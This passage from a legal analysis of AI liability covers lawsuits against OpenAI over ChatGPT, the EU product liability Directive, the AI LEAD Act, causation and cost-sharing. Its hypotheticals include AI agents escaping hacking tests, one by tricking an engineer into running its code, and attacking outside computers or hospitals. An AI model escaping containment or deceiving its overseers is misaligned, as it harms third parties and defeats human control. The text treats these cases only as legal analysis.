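A larger group of cases is under way in California, where the San Francisco Superior Court agreed on 3 February 2026 to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI from several counties (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). The court recommended San Francisco as the site and paused the cases pending the appointment of a judge to manage them. The claimants who asked for coordination allege that ChatGPT's design encouraged psychological dependence, for example by remembering intimate details and affirming users' emotions, and that OpenAI neither tested it adequately nor warned the public. Tech Justice Law,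 which represents some of the claimants, says in its *Case Update* that the cases concern OpenAI's GPT-4o and will proceed in San Francisco.

One of the 12 cases involves harm to someone other than the user. First County Bank is suing on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions about her. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, the estate could argue that Adams was a foreseeable bystander.

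Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued the company that week. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. But even a clear ruling that ChatGPT is a product would do little for someone harmed by a model that OpenAI had never released.

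### Hazards without a sale

US product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a defective product. Courts have interpreted this fairly broadly. California courts have extended liability to companies that lease out goods and, in *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), to Amazon for a hoverboard that another company sold through its website. In both situations, though, the product reached a customer through a commercial chain.

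Uber had not sold its self-driving system to anyone when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, in 2018. Similarly, a developer whose agent escapes from a test has not distributed that agent, even if the agent was badly designed. The victim would have a better argument if the developer already sold access to the same model. But the developer could reply that it never offered the copy that did the damage for sale, and that this copy was running without the safeguards in its customers' version, and a court would probably accept this.

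Traynor's reasons for strict liability arguably apply to a test escape too, since the developer could spread the cost through the prices of its other products. Ramakrishnan objects that a broader definition of distribution would have side effects because every distributor of a defective product can be liable. If giving away a model noncommercially counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built a small app around a free model and shared it could be liable for the model's defects. A court could avoid this by extending the rule only to internal tests. But it would then be holding developers strictly liable for an activity, which is what the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities is for.

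**The stolen model.** The patients' families face the same difficulty, because the developer did not sell or distribute the stolen weights. Ramakrishnan reaches the same conclusion about a developer that lends a model to an outside tester for safety research, if someone working for the tester steals it. The families would also have trouble identifying a defect, because the model may have worked as designed even though the developer was careless about security. Even if the developer had already been selling access to the model, a safer design might not have prevented the theft.

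A company that posts a model's weights for anyone to download may be distributing a product even though it charges nothing. The *Restatement* includes businesses that give away products, such as free samples, to promote other commercial activity. Ramakrishnan thinks this arguably covers a company that gives away its model for commercial advantage. For example, a company that rents out computing power may earn more if good models are free. Product liability almost certainly does not apply if a university releases a model purely for research.

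Even if product liability does apply, the victim of a modified model must prove a defect. They could argue that the design was defective because a stranger could remove the model's safeguards with a little further training. In a state that requires a reasonable alternative design, they would need to show that the developer could have built safeguards that survived such training, at an acceptable cost. If nobody knows how to do this, the design claim may fail, even though the same fact makes releasing the weights more dangerous. The *Restatement* has a narrow exception for products so dangerous and of so little use that no one should sell them, but it would not fit a widely useful model. In a negligence claim, the victim could simply argue that a careful developer would not have released the weights.

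The internal research agent in the mass-outage case is not a product either. But if it corrupted software that the developer sold to hospitals, that software would be a defective product. Injured patients might then have a claim, though shops that lost only sales would not.

### What the new EU Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the directive's purpose as adapting product liability to the digital age and the circular economy. Member states must put the rules into national law, and a 1985 directive will still cover older products. A model released earlier could come under the new rules if an upgrade changes it substantially. In England, the Consumer Protection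 Act 1987 still follows the older directive, and it is unclear how far the Act covers software.

The new Directive expressly makes software a product. Its recitals mention AI systems and say that this applies whether the software is installed or used over the internet. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The recitals add that a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. But information is not a product, so disputes could still arise over a chatbot's advice.

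The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways.

| What the claimant shows | What follows |
|---|---|
| Enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible | The court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence |
| The defendant failed to disclose that evidence | The court presumes a defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The court presumes a defect |
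| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use | The court presumes a defect |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The court presumes causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The court presumes whichever of the two is too difficult to prove |

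The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. They matter more in Europe than they would in the United States, because many European courts give claimants much less access to an opponent's documents. The presumption about malfunctions resembles the reform Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence. The recitals illustrate this presumption with a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, much like the one that injured the waitress in *Escola*.

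The Directive may also cover some internal use. A company can be liable if it puts a product into service, which means using it in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, without having placed it on the market. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A developer that used an unreleased research agent at an office in Paris could therefore be covered. The Directive has no equivalent to the AI Act's exemption for much laboratory research.

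Case law on the older directive gives this reading some support. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital made a fluid to flush a donated kidney before a transplant, and the fluid ruined the kidney. The European Court of Justice held that the hospital could not avoid liability by arguing that the fluid had never left its control. However, the hospital was treating a patient, while a developer could argue that testing an agent comes before using it commercially. A developer could also argue that a model that damages computers in the EU has not gone into service there if it runs only in California.

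A developer would have a stronger defence if the model was stolen. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The recitals mention a product that leaves the manufacturing process because of someone else and against the manufacturer's will, which fits the theft of an unreleased model well. The defence would be less certain if the developer was already using the model in its European offices.

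The Directive can cover a product that a company supplies free of charge in the course of business, but it excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied non-commercially. If another company builds such software into a commercial product, that company can be liable for defects in the software, but the original developer is not. The recitals describe open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone can use and modify, so a developer that published its model's weights but kept its training code secret might not qualify for the exclusion.

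If someone outside the developer's control substantially modifies a model and supplies it to others commercially, they count as its manufacturer. The original developer could argue that the defect arose only after release. The victim would answer that the safeguards were too easy to remove from the start. The developer could reply that the public is not entitled to expect a freely downloadable model to resist deliberate tampering. It is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

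### Why a hacked company recovers nothing

Only natural persons (human beings) have a right to compensation under the Directive. An insurer that has paid an injured person can take over that person's claim, but a company cannot claim for its own losses. For example, if a defective AI agent that its developer has put on the European market attacks computers across France, the companies affected cannot claim for their losses under the Directive. The Directive also limits the kinds of damage it covers.

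| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A hospital patient's injury | Yes |
| A freelance translator's ruined laptop, which she uses at work and at home | Yes |
| Her family photographs on the laptop, if restoring them costs money | Yes |
| Her clients' documents on the same laptop | No, because she uses them professionally |
| A company's ruined servers | No, because the owner is a company and uses them only professionally |
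| A company's bill for investigating the break-in | No, because the loss is the company's and purely economic |
| Copies of a patient's medical records | Not by itself, but possibly if the leak causes a medically recognised psychological injury |

A claim by Hugging Face under the Directive would therefore fail for three separate reasons. Hugging Face is a company, its systems are for professional use, and the agents mainly copied information. The Directive compensates for the destruction or corruption of data, which the recitals distinguish from data leaks. A European company in the same position would have to sue under national law, for example on the basis that the developer was at fault.

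A company whose property is damaged by an AI agent may have a claim under national law. After a generator caught fire in a French hospital, the European Court of Justice ruled in *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009) that the older directive did not prevent France from extending similar strict liability to business property. The new Directive likewise does not affect other liability regimes, but courts have yet to decide how much freedom this gives member states.

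### The undiscoverable-defect defence

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a developer cannot rely on its ignorance if published research had already revealed the problem.

An English case on the older directive suggests that the defence may rarely help AI developers, even though their tests cannot find every dangerous behaviour. In *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), more than 100 people had contracted hepatitis C from infected blood, some of them before a screening test existed. The High Court held that the defence was unavailable because doctors already knew about the risk, even if they could not tell which bags were infected. On this approach, a developer that knows AI agents sometimes attack outsiders could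 not use the defence just because its tests failed to show that a particular agent would. The defence might succeed if the agent caused harm through a kind of behaviour that researchers had never seen.

The defence also depends on how long the developer controls the product. A developer that hosts its model can update it at any time, so it may have to show that the defect was undiscoverable for as long as it controlled the model. A developer that posts the weights for download cannot update other people's copies, so it may only have to show that the defect was undiscoverable at release. The rule could therefore favour releasing weights, which is the riskier option. Member states can limit this problem by keeping existing exceptions to the defence or by creating new ones, in the public interest, for particular categories of product.

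### The AI Liability Directive and the AI LEAD Act

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, after concluding that member states and the Parliament were unlikely to agree. Unlike the product rules, it would have helped companies as well as individuals and would not have required a defective product. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, and national law would have determined which losses a claimant could recover.

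The proposal had two main parts. First, it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken the relevant duty of care. Second, if a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, the proposal would have let the court presume that this fault caused the AI system's output, as long as that link was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

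This would have given a hacked company limited help. "High-risk" had the same meaning as in the AI Act, where it mainly covers uses such as recruitment and medical devices. An agent in a hacking test would probably not have qualified as high-risk, so the victim could not have used the new right to disclosure. The victim could still have relied on the presumption about causation if the court found causation too hard to prove. But in a test escape, the victim usually has more trouble proving what the developer did wrong than proving causation, and the proposal would have left that burden in place.

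In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill, which has not become law, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. This would spare each state's courts from having to decide whether software is a product. Developers would include anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies an AI system, whether for internal use or for others. A company testing an unreleased agent would count, as would someone who retrained a downloaded model to remove its safeguards.

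It is less clear whether the bill would cover harm before release. Its claims for defective design and inadequate warnings are based on existing product liability law, under which courts judge a product as it was when the manufacturer sold or distributed it. An agent that escapes during testing has not yet been sold or distributed. The victim could argue that the bill's reference to internal use would be largely pointless if the law required a sale. The developer would answer that the phrase only defines who counts as a developer, and that the victim must still show a defect at the time of sale or distribution. If Congress wants the bill to cover escapes during testing, it should say that a developer can be liable for a defective system once the developer first runs it with access to the outside world.

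## Several parties: who pays, and how causation is shown

The AI LEAD Act would define who counts as a developer, but the developer is only one of the parties a victim might sue. If attackers use a stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers and patients die, the families might also sue the attackers, the thief, the company that hosted the weights and any outside tester that kept a copy. The families would have to show that each defendant did something that makes it liable, and that this led to the deaths.

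### The possible defendants

When an AI agent escapes from a test, there are few possible defendants because one company trained the agent, set up the test and ran it. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST's complaint describes OpenAI as both the developer and the deployer of the AI that caused the harm. There are more when a model has moved between companies, or when people outside the developer helped decide how to test or release it.

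| Defendant | Ground for a claim | How realistic the claim is |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own negligence, or strict liability where that applies | The main target in all four test cases |
| Parent company | Its own part in an unsafe decision | Good if it approved the test or release |
| Investors | The same | Poor, unless they helped run the project |
| Directors and executives | Personal involvement in the wrong | Possible, but hard to prove from outside |
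| Researchers | Their own carelessness | Possible, but the employer normally pays |
| Cloud provider | Careless security of its own | Poor, unless its own systems failed |
| Outside evaluator | Careless storage or testing | Good on fault, but it may have little money |
| Firm that adapts the model | Careless modification or use | Good |
| User | Careless or criminal use | Good if the victim can identify the user |
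| Thief or attacker | Intentional tort | Clearly liable, but unlikely to pay |

Limited liability protects most owners from normally having to pay their company's debts, including any damages it owes, though they can lose the money they invested. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi injured a pedestrian. The owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make him personally liable. Courts make exceptions for owners who abuse a company's separate status, for example by treating its money as their own.

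A parent company can also be liable for its own actions. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the US Supreme Court distinguished a parent that merely owns a subsidiary from one that helps run the polluting plant. The UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue a mine's British parent in *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), partly because the parent had published environmental standards for the whole group and said it enforced them. A parent that writes an AI subsidiary's safety policy and approves its tests could therefore owe a duty to the people those tests endanger, while a pension fund that owns some of the shares would not.

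Claimants are already suing parties other than the operating company. LASST's suit includes the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Fortune (2025) reports that Suzanne Adams's heirs also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, over her killing. Their complaint alleges that Microsoft approved a model's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overrode safety objections. If the heirs prove this, Microsoft and Altman would answer for their own decisions, so limited liability would not protect them.

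An employee who carelessly injures someone is personally liable, even if they were doing their job. An engineer who carelessly connected a test network to the internet could therefore be sued alongside her employer. Victims seldom sue the employee, because the employer has more money and California requires employers to cover most losses that employees incur through their work. Directors who supervised badly have usually breached a duty to the company, so people outside the company generally cannot sue them.

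A cloud provider often does not know what its customers are testing. A claim against it would have to show that the provider itself was at fault, for example by leaving the stored weights open to other customers. An outside evaluator that keeps a dangerous model on an unprotected laptop is in much the same legal position as a careless developer, but a small non-profit would be able to pay very little in damages.

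### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Carelessness is a *factual cause* of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it (the "but for" test). In *Barnett v. Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic went to a London hospital, where the doctor on duty sent him away without examining him. The watchman died a few hours later. The doctor had been careless, but the hospital was not liable because treatment would have come too late to save him.

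The test applies to the careless part of the developer's conduct. Suppose a developer forgets to block its test network's internet access, but the agent escapes by tricking an engineer into running its code on another machine. The open internet access did not cause the harm the agent went on to do, so the victim would have to point to a different mistake, such as letting engineers run the agent's code without checking it.

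One set of events can also raise several causal questions, and evidence that settles one may not settle another. Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself, and in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside the one over her death. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to the suicide (Daily Journal, 2026).

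Weil argues that the "but for" test will defeat many negligence claims, because AI models are so opaque that victims cannot show that more testing would have prevented a particular injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the test when it would shut out a whole class of deserving claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. It was very hard to prove that the excess dose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

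California's Supreme Court went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son had drowned unseen in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. The court made the hotel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths.

This reasoning would considerably help someone harmed by an agent that escaped a test. Developers isolate hacking tests because agents might attack outside computers, so if a badly isolated agent does attack one, a jury could infer that the poor isolation caused the harm. The reasoning would help less if the developer had only skipped some safety tests, since nobody may know what those tests would have found. Ramakrishnan adds that judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. He expects this to continue even under strict liability, though judges might no longer say so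 openly.

### The stolen model, from weak security to attack

Every event has factual causes stretching back indefinitely, so a claimant must also prove proximate cause. Courts usually ask whether the harm was foreseeable, or whether it was one of the risks that made the conduct careless. The answer often depends on how broadly they describe that risk. Lior (2024) points out in *Holding AI Accountable* that experts constantly warn that AI systems may pursue the wrong goals, but that any particular failure is extremely hard to predict. She wants courts to use the broader description, because companies could otherwise avoid liability altogether. Yao accepts that general foreseeability can help establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not determine how to divide fault among several parties.

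Suppose a developer lets 300 employees copy the weights of a private model without anyone else's approval. One of them sells a copy to a criminal group, which uses it to attack the hospital. The families must first show that the weak security led to the theft. If the thief was one of the few people whom even a strict developer would have trusted with full access, tighter rules might not have prevented it.

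The families must also show that the attackers used this model. According to *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, the main task in a theft investigation is likely to be finding out whether someone stole a suspect model or legitimately trained it for a similar purpose. This is easy if the police seize a server containing identical weights, but if they have only the code that the attackers left on the hospital's computers, it may be impossible to tell which model wrote it.

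The developer will probably argue that the crimes broke the causal chain. Its best precedent may be the Tenth Circuit's *Henry v. Merck and Company, Inc* (1989). Valerie Jones, a technician at a chemical plant in Oklahoma, took a cupful of sulphuric acid from unlocked storage and threw it in the face of her sister-in-law, Gwendolyn Henry. A jury awarded Henry and her husband $485,000 against the company, but the appeals court reversed it. Under Oklahoma law, a later act breaks the chain if it is independent of the original carelessness, enough by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. The court found that Jones's crimes met all three conditions. It also agreed with a Nebraska court that an office should not be liable if a secretary steals a pair of shears and stabs someone.

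The families' best answer is that the attack was foreseeable. The Tenth Circuit stressed that sulphuric acid was easy to buy, that there was no evidence of people commonly stealing it or using it as a weapon, and that Jones had been a model employee. By contrast, a developer that keeps a model private because it is so good at hacking knows why criminals would want it. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a crime does not free someone from liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that make their conduct careless. Theft and its consequences are the main hazards that securing the weights is meant to prevent.

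The families would also rely on the anthrax case, the Supreme Court of Florida's *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008). The complaint alleged that samples had been going missing from the Army laboratory since 1992. The court emphasised that potential victims could do almost nothing to protect themselves once the anthrax was loose. But it decided only that the laboratory owed a duty of care, the question referred to it by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. It noted that a defendant who owes a duty can still win if the claimant cannot prove proximate cause. The United States (2011) asked the trial court to end the case, partly for lack of factual cause. The parties settled that year for $2.5 million, without a trial.

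The sale gives the developer another wrongdoer to blame, but it probably does not change the result if the attack follows within weeks, since thieves often sell what they steal. The developer's argument would be stronger if the buyers spent years turning the model into something different. An unpatched server at the hospital would probably not break the chain of causation either, because attackers look for careless targets. The hospital might have to share the cost, though.

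English courts draw a similar distinction. In *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped while their guards slept and damaged a yacht, and the House of Lords held that the guards could owe its owner a duty of care. In *Smith v. Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords rejected claims against the owner of an empty cinema that vandals had set on fire, because the owner had no reason to expect this. A developer storing a powerful hacking model is more like the guards, because it controls something it knows is dangerous.

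### When the developer chose to release the model

A court can examine a developer's deliberate decision to post its weights for download, but proximate cause may be harder to prove than after a theft. The nearest precedents concern companies that sold ordinary materials to the public. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the manufacturer of fertiliser allegedly used in the bomb. They argued that a jury could find the bombing reasonably foreseeable, but the manufacturer won in the Western District of Oklahoma (*Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc*, 1996). The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that had filed a brief supporting the manufacturer, reports in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1997) that the crime broke the causal chain.

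Another federal appeals court rejected a similar claim over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, even though the claimant alleged that the manufacturers could have made their fertiliser harder to detonate. Someone harmed by a modified model would similarly argue that its safeguards were too easy to remove.

The comparison with fertiliser is limited because bombers use a tiny fraction of all fertiliser, whereas developers expect people to remove the safeguards from almost any popular open model. On the other hand, Ramakrishnan notes that the vast range of possible misuses makes the risk hard to insure. A victim's claim would be strongest if the developer's own tests had shown that an altered version could do what the criminal later did, such as disable a hospital's systems.

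OpenAI is making a related argument about ChatGPT, a service it still controls. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. A developer that has given its model away knows even less about its users, but a court might give that ignorance less weight because it results from how the developer chose to release the model.

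### If another model could have done it

A model is not a factual cause of an attack if the attacker would have found the same instructions elsewhere, for example by spending ten more minutes on a search engine. The test should be what this attacker would have done without the model, not what an expert could have found. The model is therefore a factual cause if the attacker is a novice who would have given up after a day of searching.

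The argument is less attractive if the alternative was another careless developer's model. Suppose two developers carelessly release models that can attack hospitals, and the attacker uses one but would otherwise have used the other. On a strict "but for" test, neither release made a difference, so the families would recover nothing because two companies were careless instead of one. When two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, courts avoid this result by treating both fires as causes. But both fires reached the house, and only one model took part in the attack, so a court would have to extend the rule or hold that the model the attacker used was a cause regardless of what might have replaced it.

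Sometimes nobody knows which of several models the attackers used. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and one of them hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved DES, a drug that pregnant women had taken to prevent miscarriages. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later, and few could discover which of about 200 possible manufacturers had made their mothers' pills. The same court introduced *market-share liability*, under which each manufacturer pays damages in proportion to its market share unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. If three manufacturers had shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, they would pay $5 million, $3 million and $2 million of a $10 million award.

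Lior thinks this approach suits AI because a few companies dominate the industry, their models are similar, and some harms may take years to appear. It could also encourage developers to keep track of what they distribute. But she acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply the doctrine to products other than DES, partly because it requires the products to be interchangeable. DES pills from different companies were about equally dangerous, whereas AI models differ greatly in their hacking ability and in how easily people can remove their safeguards. A developer with half the users might therefore have created a twentieth of the danger. A stolen model also has no market share if its developer never sold it.

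Ramakrishnan considers asbestos litigation the most important practical example of courts relaxing the rules on causation, which they did because workers with cancer often could not prove whose asbestos had caused it. In the English case *Barker v. Corus* (2006), the House of Lords divided liability by risk instead of market share, making each careless employer pay only in proportion to how much it had added to a worker's risk of mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer. Parliament restored full liability for that disease within months.

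### All-or-nothing and proportional recovery

Even if everyone knows which model the attackers used, it may be unclear whether the attack would have failed without it. Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds 4% of the time without the model and 10% of the time with it. Out of 1,000 attacks with the model, 100 succeed, and about 40 of those would have succeeded anyway. The chance that the model caused any particular success is therefore 60%.

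Under the usual all-or-nothing rule, a claimant who proves that causation is more likely than not recovers the full loss, and any other claimant recovers nothing. Under a proportional rule, each claimant recovers a share of the loss equal to the probability of causation. The table assumes that the developer is otherwise liable and that the victims have no better evidence than these averages.

| Success rate without the model | Success rate with it | Probability that the model caused a success | All-or-nothing recovery | Proportional recovery |
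|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 60% | $1 million each, $100 million in total | $600,000 each, $60 million in total |
| 6% | 10% | 40% | Nothing | $400,000 each, $40 million in total |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the developer pays $40 million too much in the first case and $40 million too little in the second. The developer pays for the whole loss if the model more than doubles the success rate, and otherwise pays nothing.

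In a negligence case, a court should compare the developer's model with the one a careful developer would have released. If better safeguards would have kept the success rate to 7%, the developer's carelessness accounts for only three of the ten percentage points. The probability that carelessness caused a particular success is then 30%, so the victims recover nothing under the all-or-nothing rule, even though the model itself probably caused their losses. Under strict liability, the 60% figure would apply, which would help victims considerably.

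These figures also hold only if the model does not attract more attackers. If it increased the number of attacks from 1,000 to 2,000, successes would rise from 40 to 200, and 80% of them would be attributable to the model.

US courts have accepted proportional recovery mainly in medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis had reduced a cancer patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. Washington's highest court let his estate sue, although he would probably have died even with a timely diagnosis. The House of Lords rejected a comparable claim in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005).

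A proportional rule would give developers better incentives, because they would pay for roughly the harm they caused, whether a model's effect was large or small. But in the first case it would compensate 40 people whose losses the model did not cause, and pay the other 60 less than they lost. The rule also depends on success rates that nobody may have measured. It makes most sense when there are many similar attacks and no individual evidence. If a log shows that attackers had failed for weeks until the model found a flaw for them, a court should rely on the log.

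Developers usually have such logs only for models they host, which gives them a reason to release weights instead. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would strengthen this incentive. Under negligence, a developer that releases weights without a good reason is more likely to be found careless, and strict liability would remove that deterrent.

### Dividing the cost

Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the full damages from any liable defendant, which can then seek *contribution* from the others. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the victim bears the loss if one cannot pay.

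Suppose the families' losses are $10 million, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the attackers, 30% to the developer and 10% to the hospital. Nobody can find the attackers. Under joint and several liability, the families can collect all $10 million from the developer, which can recover $1 million from the hospital. Under several liability, the developer pays $3 million, the hospital pays $1 million and the families do not recover the other $6 million. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as lost earnings, and several liability to noneconomic losses, such as grief. If $4 million of the total was economic, the developer could owe that $4 million plus 30% of the remaining $6 million, for a total of $5.8 million.

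The result depends heavily on whether a criminal's fault reduces the developer's share. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California jury assigned 75% of the fault for an assault to the attacker and 20% to the bar where it happened, and the bar owed only 20% of the non-economic damages. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, by contrast, someone who is liable for failing to protect a victim from the specific risk of an intentional tort must also cover the wrongdoer's share. This seems the better rule for a stolen model, because otherwise the developer pays less for failing to stop the criminals when a jury puts more of the blame on them.

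When several companies jointly control an AI agent, Lior would hold each of them liable for the whole loss. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would do the same for frontier developers that contribute to a catastrophe, then divide the cost among them according to how much each one's conduct contributed to the harm.

### Contracts that move liability downstream

Companies can use contracts to change who finally pays. For example, a developer may require a firm that builds an app on its model to reimburse any damages the developer has to pay. The Future of Life Institute objects that developers use such clauses to push liability onto smaller companies that can hardly test or fix the model, and its bill would void these clauses. Even when a clause is valid, the victim keeps any claim against the developer, and the developer can recover only as much as the smaller company can pay.

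In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues for relying much more on contracts. He thinks companies doing business with each other can best decide how to share foreseeable risks, and he compares tort lawsuits to a casino. Under his proposal, AI systems would negotiate each contract using estimates of the risk, so a developer might take on much more of a florist's risk than a hospital's. In return for taking part, developers would get a shield from tort claims. Legislatures could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about their models.

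This could work well between a developer and its business customers, because customers would pay more for dangerous uses, giving them a reason to avoid those uses. Ball accepts that his system probably could not cover catastrophic risks by itself. He also suggests that the contracts could include compensation for bystanders. But a contract between two companies cannot remove a bystander's right to sue, so the shield would need legislation. A reader points out in a comment below the essay that the terms a bystander would accept depend on what they could claim without a contract. If the law gave bystanders nothing, a developer would have little reason to offer them much.

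Contracts would matter most in the mass outage, since some of the affected organisations may be the developer's customers. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Delta Air Lines in July 2024, Delta estimated its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract with the airline capped its liability at single-digit millions. Delta's passengers had not signed that contract. Van der Merwe and colleagues note in Lawfare that the duty of care does not depend on having a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it. A patient injured when a hospital's systems fail could therefore sue the developer for negligence, even if the hospital had agreed to cap the developer's liability for the hospital's own losses.

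## Liability for risk before anyone is hurt

A patient injured in an outage can sue the developer that caused it, but one who was only endangered usually cannot. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter on a New York railway, worked for about three years in tunnels where asbestos dust covered him. His experts put his added risk of dying from cancer at up to 5%. In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that he could not recover damages for his fear of cancer unless he developed symptoms, and refused him a lump sum for medical check-ups.

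The Court worried about a flood of claims, because millions of Americans had worked around asbestos. It also worried about how juries would tell serious fears from trivial ones. Paying everyone in danger could also use up money needed by people who later fall ill. English law is similar. In *Rothwell v. Chemical & Insulating* (2007), the House of Lords rejected claims by workers whose lungs showed harmless scarring from asbestos, even though the scars proved exposure.

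US federal courts also have a constitutional reason to refuse damages for risk alone. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not claim damages in federal court, because the agency had not sent their files to anyone. State courts set their own rules on who may sue.

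### A dangerous test that ends well

Suppose a developer tests a hacking agent on a poorly isolated network. The test has a one-in-1,000 chance of shutting down a region's hospitals and killing 10,000 of its 10 million residents. The test causes no harm, and an employee later tells a newspaper about it.

The developer may well have been careless, but no resident has a negligence claim. The expected number of deaths was ten, so if a court valued each life at $10 million, the risk would come to $100 million, or $10 per resident. A class action could collect that sum, but a court should charge for the risk or the harm, not both, because otherwise the developer would pay twice. It would owe $100 million for every such test, plus $100 billion for the one in 1,000 that went wrong, which averages another $100 million per test.

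If the developer is liable only after harm occurs, it must be able to pay $100 billion in damages to have the right incentive to prevent that harm. Some scholars would therefore base damages partly on harm that nearly happened.

Some courts compensate people for the cost of dealing with a danger. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), a town's landfill had contaminated residents' wells, and New Jersey's highest court let them recover the cost of regular medical tests, but nothing for their increased risk of illness. In *Anderson v. Hannaford Brothers* (2011), a federal appeals court let a grocery chain's customers seek the cost of replacing their bank cards after hackers stole the card numbers. By analogy, a company could argue that when an agent escapes, its developer should pay for checking the company's servers for hidden code. In the example, though, the agent never left the network,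 so no outside company needs to check its servers.

### When a court will stop an activity

A claimant can seek an injunction to prevent harm before anyone is injured. Before granting one that lasts until trial, a US judge generally considers whether the claimant is likely to win, whether they are likely to suffer harm that money could not repair, whether that harm outweighs the burden on the defendant, and where the public interest lies. Money cannot repair death, so the hardest part for a claimant who fears a mass-casualty accident will be showing that the accident is likely.

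In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's sonar training off California because the noise could injure whales. Lower courts had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court required the groups to show that such harm was likely. It added that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the danger to whales even if injury was likely. A one-in-1,000 chance of harm would fall far short of that standard, and a developer that tests agents to find security flaws could also argue that its need for realistic testing outweighs the risk.

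Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. In 2010, a federal appeals court held that one of them had no right to sue because the feared harm was speculative. Someone who wants to stop an AI test has better evidence, because AI agents have escaped from tests. But the escapes so far are much stronger evidence of future break-ins than of a future disaster that kills 10,000 people.

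A more helpful precedent is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company had buried toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with permits from state regulators. The chemicals had not yet injured anyone, but experts expected the ground to sink and the waste to leak. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste. Justice Howard Ryan agreed and added that courts should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe. His approach would suit catastrophic AI risks, but cases would then depend on the kind of probability estimate that experts dispute most.

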